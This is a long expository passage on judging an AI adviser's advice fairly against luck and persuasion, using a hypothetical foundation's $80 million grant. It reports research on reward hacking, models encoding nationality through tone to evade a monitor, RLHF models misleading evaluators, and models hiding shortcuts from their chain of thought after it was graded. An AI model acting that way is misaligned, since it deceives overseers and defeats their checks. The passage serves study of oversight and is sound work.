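Before the rescaling, the honest forecast earns the most. Afterwards it earns the least, and the training pushes the model towards 90%.

Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic score instead of the squared error and found the effect in a simulation with 10,000 questions whose true odds they knew. Models trained with the rescaling gave the lowest available probability to events with less than a 50% chance and the highest to events with more than a 50% chance. Without the rescaling, the forecasts closely matched the true odds. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with the rescaling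 and about 4 without it.

The rescaling made the models overconfident, but they were about as good as the others at picking the likelier outcome. A client who only counted correct calls wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Researchers can now train language models directly on how events turned out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) first trained a fairly small open model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

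The test used 1,265 questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question had resolved. Its Brier scale is half the size of the forecasting tournament's, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
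| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. That is a fairly modest improvement, and the market was still much better. In a simulation of betting on every question, the trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39.

Turtel and colleagues also encountered the rescaling problem. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including some of exactly zero for events that were merely unlikely. Removing the rescaling cut that share to 8% but made the reasoning less readable, with some answers switching between Chinese and English in mid-sentence. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't train a model to explain itself well, so they added penalties for gibberish and an optional reward for good explanations.

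More recent work mainly increases the supply of questions and expands what the model can do with them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to produce many training questions from daily news. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that collects questions each evening that should resolve the next day, records the model's forecasts, and later uses the answers to update the model.

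*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that forecast on several dates, again using the Brier score. It includes a proof that maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the sum of two gaps. One gap comes from missing relevant information, and the other from turning the information found into the wrong probability. A research adviser could likewise overlook a failed trial, or read about it and draw the wrong conclusion.

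Language models still do not beat the best available forecasts on their own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, and calibrated forecasts from an outside source scored 0.076. Combining the two brought the score down to 0.073, so the models knew something that the other forecasts had missed. (These scores are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues, because the questions were different and may have been easier.)

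### Why strategy offers few such lessons

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew its test questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. The foundation will get one result in five years, and even 1,000 foundations like it would produce only 1,000. Each result would show only how the chosen option turned out, whereas a forecasting question usually gets an answer regardless of the forecast.

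History contains many more strategic decisions, but they make poor training cases because their outcomes are probably in the model's training data. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once and in date order, because a model that saw old questions again after their answers were known "learns the future" instead of learning to forecast. The outcome of the Afghan Surge, for example, is already in the training data, so rewarding a model for advising against the Surge would teach it little about judging a war with an unknown ending, and could teach it to treat every past failure as foreseeable.

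Forecasting questions that resolve the next day have neither problem. But forecasting is only part of a strategic adviser's job, and it isn't clear how well skill at next-day questions carries over to research that takes five years.

### Rewarding each step

Approval is an attractive reward when results are scarce, because a judge can approve or reject a plan immediately. The early experiments with language models used mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared rewarding a model for the right final answer with rewarding it for sound steps. Feedback on the answer alone produced few wrong answers with less labelling, but getting few errors in the reasoning required feedback on the steps, or something close to it. The paper's general rule is to reward outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to reward the process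 otherwise. Lightman and colleagues studied step-by-step feedback further in 2023.

Rewarding results has since become a standard approach where a computer can check the answer. Turtel and colleagues credit it with recent gains in mathematics and programming, where a model's answer must match an exact number or its code must pass tests. Strategy has no such check, so the 2022 rule points towards rewarding the process. But an overseer judging whether a research approach is promising has much less to go on than a competent marker, who can usually tell whether one line of algebra follows from the one before.

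Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, extended the idea to plans with several steps. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Their method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two kinds of training choose each step to maximise different sums:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards from later steps
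- MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be later

The model is "myopic" because later rewards don't affect how it is trained on the current step. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, who must judge the step without looking at what it led to and so can't show outcome bias. If the foundation's AI system had been trained this way, its reward would have depended on how good the $80 million recommendation looked at the time, and the trial five years later would not have affected it.

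Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three small settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

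In the second, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

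The third was a simple game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*) analysed the published data and found that ordinary training led to this cheat 91.5% of the time, while MONA never led to it.

That version of MONA had an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples which actions to approve. The best version with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. He trained it for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

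The benefit disappeared when the overseer's ratings depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rated it by how well the resulting decision scored. The model soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, who can take as long as they like and even commission research or set up a prediction market.

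However, an adviser trained with MONA would be unlikely to recommend a sound plan whose merits its overseer couldn't see, and some of the best strategic advice may be of that kind. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't safely evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

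### What a persuadable overseer teaches

MONA's overseer can still be wrong. Suppose the overseer likes stories about a single breakthrough and values concentrating the foundation's money at 45, when it is really worth 30. If the overseer correctly values spreading the money at 36, the model gets a higher reward by recommending concentration every time. The effects of luck would average out over many cases, but this error favors concentration in all of them, so training on more cases reinforces it. Seven out of ten of the resulting trials would fail, and the training would never use those results.

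The model can also cause the overseer to make mistakes. If a style of argument raises approval of every plan by the same amount, the model will learn to use it for good and bad plans alike. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later rewards but still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, which they illustrate with a model making a human judge think that an action will turn out well. They advise keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately, but the foundation's board receives a whole strategy in one report.

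Approval can be a useful reward. In the index-fund experiment, people followed the neutral chatbot more often when it promoted the better fund, so a reward for agreement would have taught it to promote that fund. Training on approval goes wrong when overseers prefer the worse plan, or when a model can gain more approval by improving its argument than by improving its advice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly, or that a model of their ratings predicts they would. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained this way learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

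For comparison, the researchers trained models with a perfect reward. The question-answering model earned it only for a correct answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. The models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A board that chose its AI adviser by the quality of its arguments might therefore reject one trained on results in favour of one that was right less often.

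Liang and colleagues (2025) later had overseers look at a simulated outcome of the AI system's answer before rating it, which makes flattery less rewarding. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback brings back the problem they saw when approval depended on results. Both points seem right. Overseers are easier to persuade when they see no results, but relying on results gives the model a reason to produce good-looking ones by means nobody intended. Simulating a five-year research programme would also require a good model of which approaches work, and a foundation that had one would have little need for the advice.

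### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an ideal basis for process evaluation. In the loan experiment, the model's reasoning on the rewritten applications covered income, expenses and education, although the applicant's nationality was driving the decision.

Google accidentally produced a similar gap in a training run that also graded the model's written reasoning, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

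Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features are a fair measure, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. The number it did mention therefore fell from 89 to about 80, so a reader who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

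This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, and that model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the first model to stop mentioning them. OpenAI researchers had earlier seen models hide their intentions after training that penalised bad thoughts in their reasoning.

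Accidents like this do not always have such clear effects. OpenAI also mistakenly graded written reasoning, usually called "chain of thought" (CoT), and its investigation concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was largely reassured. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such mistakes make a model's behaviour harder to interpret. People may miss misconduct, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. If a company then uses the model's reasoning to help train its successor, the successor may partly inherit the habit.

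Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a model was much better at detecting another model's reward hacking when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. They left open how completely such reasoning reflects what produces the answer. Even after Google's accidental penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore strong evidence of one, but finding no problem there is weaker evidence that none exists, especially if anyone has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks clean.

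If the foundation's board can check an argument from beginning to end, it doesn't matter how its AI system reached the recommendation. Mathematicians often guess a result before they find the proof, and the proof is no worse for it. But the board can't fully check the system's report on six research approaches from the report alone, because it is a selection from thousands of papers. If the system favoured concentrating the money because its overseers had liked bold plans, and then chose papers to fit, every citation could still be accurate. The board would have to search the literature itself to find the trials the report left out.

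## Which ways of judging advice guard against both luck and persuasion?

A fair grade for an adviser should not depend on the luck of a single result or on the adviser's skill at arguing. Most methods guard against only one of these. Grading advice before the result arrives removes luck but leaves the grader with little to judge except the argument. Scoring forecasts removes the argument's influence, but luck still affects the score until there are many forecasts.

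### Grading before the result arrives

The foundation's board could grade its AI system's advice in the week it arrives and refuse to change the grade after the trial, so that the trial's result can't affect it. In the Tilburg investment game, clients who had to set the reward before the draw paid almost the same to agents who later won as to those who later lost.

Hiding the result from graders does not guard against persuasion, because they then rely more on how the advice reads, and long explanations read well. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared explanations from the American forecasting tournament. Those that the organisers showed to other forecasters as tips averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample, but the forecasts behind them were about as accurate as those in the main sample.

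AI judges can have the same weakness. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three models grade the reasoning behind investment decisions before any returns were known. They included 50 explanations that were correct but no longer than about 45 words. On a five-point scale, these scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary explanations, a gap that covers most of the scale. Some of this penalty may be fair, since a short explanation can leave out relevant risks.

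The judges in that study agreed fairly well about overall scores (0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less about whether an explanation took account of the portfolio's limits (0.20), and any single judge's ranking depended on which company had made that judge. Good agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if all the judges favor long answers.

In one test of AI advisers, the judge gave its top ranking to the adviser with the worst results. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) attributes this to the judge favoring fluent answers that recommend too many interventions. The test used one family of judges on one task, and the researchers decided for themselves what counted as good results, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

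*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues more generally that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning behind it reliably. Nobody on the foundation's board knows which approach is right either. The board can reduce the advantage of polished writing by requiring every recommendation to be written on the same short form, but it will still be grading a piece of writing.

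### Writing down the odds

A useful record contains the recommendation, the options the adviser rejected, the chance of success for each, what each result would be worth, and the reasons. The client can then check whether the recommendation follows from the numbers. The foundation values spreading the money at 36 and a successful new treatment at 100, so concentrating is better only if the favoured approach has more than a 36% chance of success. If the AI system had put the chance at 30% and still recommended concentrating, the board could have rejected the advice without reading any trials. The board could not have made this check if the system had written only that the approach was "promising".

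The board can also write down in advance how much each result will change its confidence, such as from 50% to 60% after a success. Recording the odds alone doesn't prevent outcome bias, but a written commitment to the size of the change at least lets other people see when the board breaks it.

Somebody other than the adviser has to keep the record. Otherwise an adviser could give six clients six different recommendations and later publish only the one that worked. Researchers have a similar problem with experiments. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, deposited the plan for a study of AI models in a public archive and recorded its digital fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain before collecting any data. But a dated record proves only what an adviser said and when, not that the recorded reasons produced the advice.

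### Scoring forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probability forecasts under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, used here in its yes-or-no form, where it is the squared error of the forecast and lower is better. If an event has a chance *p* and the adviser states *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

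The last part is the same whatever the adviser says. The rest is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so an adviser who wants a good score should state the probability they believe.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One adviser says 60% and another says 90%.

| | Says 60% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Score if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Expected score | 0.24 | 0.33 |

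Some rules that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. If the client used the plain difference instead of its square, the honest adviser's expected score would be 0.48 and the overconfident one's would be a better 0.42. An adviser who claimed to be certain would do better still.

Even under the Brier score, the overconfident adviser scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. A client who compares the two on a single case will probably choose the wrong one. The honest adviser needs about 29 independent cases to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If the overconfident adviser had said 70% instead of 90%, it would take about 260.

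The foundation can't repeat its $80 million decision, but it can score smaller forecasts on which the strategy depends, such as whether the laboratory will recruit enough patients by March, whether an early trial will find a safe dose, and whether a similar drug from another company will pass its next test. Many of these forecasts can be scored within a year or two. If other funders are pursuing the five rejected approaches, some forecasts can cover those too, so the board can learn a little about options it didn't choose.

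A good argument can't improve these scores, but luck still can, because forecasts drawn from one strategy tend to be right or wrong together. If every pair of results has a correlation of only 0.02, the board needs about 68 forecasts to match the evidence from 29 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, no number of forecasts is enough, because even thousands provide no more evidence than 20 independent ones.

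An adviser who picks the forecasting questions can pick easy ones, so the board or an outsider should choose them. An adviser can also forecast each step of a plan well but still choose a poor plan, perhaps because a better option never occurred to them.

### Testing the adviser on cases it can't remember

Past decisions would supply many more cases if the adviser didn't already know how they ended. Chang, Zhu and Chen dealt with this by removing dates and events from old market data and checking whether the dates were still recognisable. This is practical for an hour of prices but much harder for a war. A description of the Afghan Surge detailed enough to be a fair test would probably also let a model recognise it.

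The foundation's own old grant applications are a better source. They may never have been published, so an AI system is unlikely to have seen them. Staff can limit the system to what the board knew at the time and score its forecasts against what happened. However, only the funded applications have results, and luck affects each result, so the foundation would need dozens of them.

Staff can run some useful tests without knowing how the advice turned out. They can take an old application, change the main trial from a success to a failure, and ask for advice again. If the recommendation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the evidence. They can also invent a case in which one option is better whatever happens, as in the index-fund experiment, and check whether the system recommends it.

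*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, published in July 2026, offers a more general way to assess decisions without an answer key. Its method asks whether an adviser's choices fit together as they would if the adviser were weighing the value of each result by its probability. It assumes that

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(sensitivity × expected utility of the option)

An adviser with a sensitivity of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high sensitivity almost always chooses the option that is best by its own beliefs and values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the foundation's two options have expected utilities of 0.36 and 0.30. An adviser that accepts those figures would choose the better option 65% of the time with a sensitivity of 10, and 95% of the time with a sensitivity of 50. The method estimates an adviser's sensitivity from a large number of its choices.

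In simulations, the method recovered the sensitivity well but revealed little about the adviser's beliefs and values. The study also tested the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles. Changing the setting for how random a model's answers are detectably affected sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task.

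This method uses neither results nor arguments, so luck and eloquence can't affect it directly. But an adviser can be consistent and wrong. The foundation's system could get an excellent mark while giving terrible advice if it always treated the favoured approach as having a 90% chance, so a low mark is more informative than a high one.

### Checking the claims without the argument

The board can also break the AI system's report into separate claims and have people or other models who haven't seen the report check each claim against the evidence. A checker who is asked what four trials found can't be swayed by the argument that the report bases on them.

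The checkers' access to evidence may matter more than their skill. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested AI judges on whether texts were faithful to their sources, with guessing scoring 50%. The best judge scored 59% when given only the text, while the worst scored 78% when it also had the sources. So a modest checker with the trial reports is probably more useful to the board than an excellent one with only the AI system's summary.

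The wording of the question also matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), AI judges assessed explanations of why a request had been refused, when it had been refused for more than one reason. An explanation could give a correct reason and still be useless, because fixing that one problem wouldn't get the request approved. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and the marks barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked instead about the outcome of following the explanation, one judge marked the useful explanation higher in about 96% of comparisons with a useless one.

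For the foundation, "If we fund this and the next trial fails, what do we have left?" is therefore a better question than "Is this argument sound?" The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers could work out exactly whether a request would succeed, and they needed that check to find out which judges to trust.

Showing people evidence without a recommendation may also help them keep their own standards. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and a further group could explore evidence for and against the theme but got no recommendation.

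Accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI. They spent 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who got a recommendation without an explanation. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but didn't prevent the drop in how much evidence they required.

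A lower standard isn't necessarily worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and some may have been too cautious. In the foundation's case, wrongly concentrating the money loses 6 (36 − 30) and wrongly spreading it loses 9 (45 − 36), so a slightly credulous board might do better than a very sceptical one. The problem is that an AI system's presentation would set the board's standard without the board noticing.

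More seriously, checking claims separately can't reveal a trial the report left out, so at least one checker has to search the literature from scratch. Specialists may also disagree about what they find, given how little the researchers in *TASTE* agreed about proposals in their own field.

### When the judge already knows the result

People often don't think to grade advice until it has succeeded or failed. One option then is to ask an AI system to help judge it fairly. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States.

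Participants imagined being a taxi driver with a passenger who had to catch a flight. A very accurate app gave the chance of arriving late as 15% on one route and 11% on the other. Participants read that they had taken the 11% route, and that the passenger had either caught the flight or missed it because of a slow truck. They then chose a route for the next trip. Without AI, about 65% switched to the worse route after the passenger missed the flight, compared with about 33% after the passenger caught it.

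That gap of 32 percentage points fell to 10 among people who had to consult a chatbot before answering. Offering the chatbot without requiring its use, or having it ask reflective questions instead of giving answers, made no significant difference. So the gap may have shrunk because people copied a correct answer rather than because they learned to ignore luck.

Uneven dropout also makes the comparison less reliable. Only 70% of those who had to use the chatbot finished the survey, against 94% of those without it, and the people who quit differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that in the worst case this could greatly weaken the result or reverse it. In another part of the trial, the same chatbot made people more likely to fall for a marketing trick in which a seller adds a poor option to make an expensive one look good.

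Whether AI judges show outcome bias seems to depend on the model and the task. The simulated respondents in *Twin-2K-500* showed none in the heart case. But Nakayashiki cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which knowing the outcome affected language models much more than it affected people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related known bias, in which AI judges overlook errors in the reasoning and consider only whether the final answer is correct.

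Nakayashiki's experiment is the most direct test on recent models. It used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs, one tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, but the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the latest result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run.

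| Note in memory after an unlucky failure | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, if the writer was told to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson written under neutral instructions that allowed "no change" | 3.1% |

With an irrelevant note, the models had information about the failure, but it almost never affected their choices. They chose the worse tool more often when a model had turned the failure into a lesson. The 11 models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time with the failure lesson. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

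Some of this may have been reasonable, since a recent failure could mean that a tool has broken. The effect was much smaller (4 percentage points instead of 18) when the log included a statement that failures were independent. The models were also choosing tools rather than grading advisers. Still, the foundation should be wary of asking an AI system to write up "lessons learned" from one failed grant, because another system may later treat a piece of bad luck as a rule.

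Telling a model to ignore a result may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models decisions to make about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each model's answers when it knew the person's race and gender were from its answers when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.9 in log odds. It rose to 4.6 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.2 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from those the model made without the information.

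A model has an advantage over a person here, because the user can open a new session without the information. Christian and Mazor found that when models could consult a fresh copy of themselves, they mostly adopted its answer. They did not test knowledge of results, but the same method should work for grading advice if the user gives a new session only the documents that existed when the foundation made its decision. It won't work if the result was in the news before the model's training ended.

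### Limiting how far advice can move the client

A client can also protect itself by deciding in advance how much influence an adviser may have. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out the best way to do this for a client who knows the chance that an adviser is honest but nothing about what a dishonest one would say, and who therefore plans for the worst case.

Their rule gives the client a "trust region" of beliefs. If the adviser reports a probability inside the region, the client accepts it. If the report is more extreme, the client treats it as if it were at the nearest edge of the region. Suppose a client thinks a statement is equally likely to be true or false, the adviser knows which it is, and the client's loss is the squared error of her final estimate. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is honest, she should treat any report above 80% as 80% and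 any report below 20% as 20%. At a 50% chance of honesty, the region shrinks to her original belief, and she should ignore the adviser. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she should also ignore the adviser at any chance below 50% whenever there are only two possible states of the world. With more states, advice can be worth hearing even from an adviser who is probably dishonest.

When the client has just two actions and no information of her own, the best rule is generally to follow the advice completely or ignore it. Suppose the board thinks the favoured approach is equally likely to have a 30% or a 45% chance, and that its AI system knows which. If the board ignores the system and concentrates the money anyway, the expected value is 37.5. Following an honest system is worth 40.5 on average, because the board would concentrate only when the chance was 45%. Following a system that always recommends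 the wrong option is worth 33. The board should therefore follow the system only if it is more than 60% likely to be honest:

33 + 7.5 × (chance of honesty) > 37.5

This protects against persuasion because a better argument doesn't change the limit. But the 60% depends on the board's estimate of the AI system's honesty, and a system that argues well may raise that estimate too. The rule is also very cautious about systems that are merely overconfident or eager to please, since these don't choose the worst possible advice every time.

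### Grading the foundation's advice

Each method makes up for a weakness in another, so the foundation would do best to combine them. Grading forecasters on both process and accuracy also worked reasonably well in the tournament. Suppose the board had combined the methods to judge the original recommendation to put $80 million into one approach. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the case.

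Before asking for advice, staff test the system on 40 old applications. When they reverse the result of an important trial, the recommendation usually changes, so the system passes. The system then recommends concentrating the money and puts the chance of success at 45%. An outsider writes 60 shorter questions about the six approaches, and the system forecasts the answers.

Three specialists read the published trials without seeing the system's report. They put the chance at 28%, 33% and 41%, an average of 34%. Concentrating the money is worthwhile only if the chance is above 36%, so the recommendation follows from the system's own odds but not from the specialists' average. The specialists found no false claims in the report, though one found a failed trial that it didn't mention.

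The board puts the chance that the advice is good at 40%, meaning that the evidence supports a 45% chance of success rather than 30%. It records this grade, and that a successful trial will raise it to 50% and a failed one will lower it to 34%. At that grade, the approach has a 36% chance of success overall (0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 30%), so concentrating the money and spreading it are worth the same. Suppose the board follows the advice.

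Two years later, the outcomes of most of the short-term forecasts are known. Of 20 events to which the system gave about a 45% chance, seven happened. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly accurate forecaster would see seven or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the board leaves its grade unchanged. When the large trial succeeds in the fifth year, the board raises the grade to 50%, as it had promised.

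After five years, the board thinks the advice was as likely to be poor as good. That judgment is a better basis for the next round of grants than the success alone. The board has reason to keep using the system to find evidence and make forecasts, but not yet to let its recommendation decide where $80 million goes.

Some parts of this grade can't be checked. One trial can't show whether the approach had a 30% or a 45% chance, and no later trial will show what the other five approaches would have achieved with the money. The grade also depends on values the board chose. If the board thought a modest advance was worth 50 rather than 60, spreading the money would be worth only 30, and the specialists' 34% would then support concentrating it.

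Other parts can be only partly checked. The specialist found one missing trial, but nobody can be sure that it was the only one or that the system left it out by accident. Skill at two-year forecasts may not carry over to a five-year programme. The system might also behave better when it recognises a test. Dworczak and Smolin mention research on hiding from an AI system whether a task is real, but the system may still be able to tell that the foundation's old applications are old and that a request about $80 million is real.
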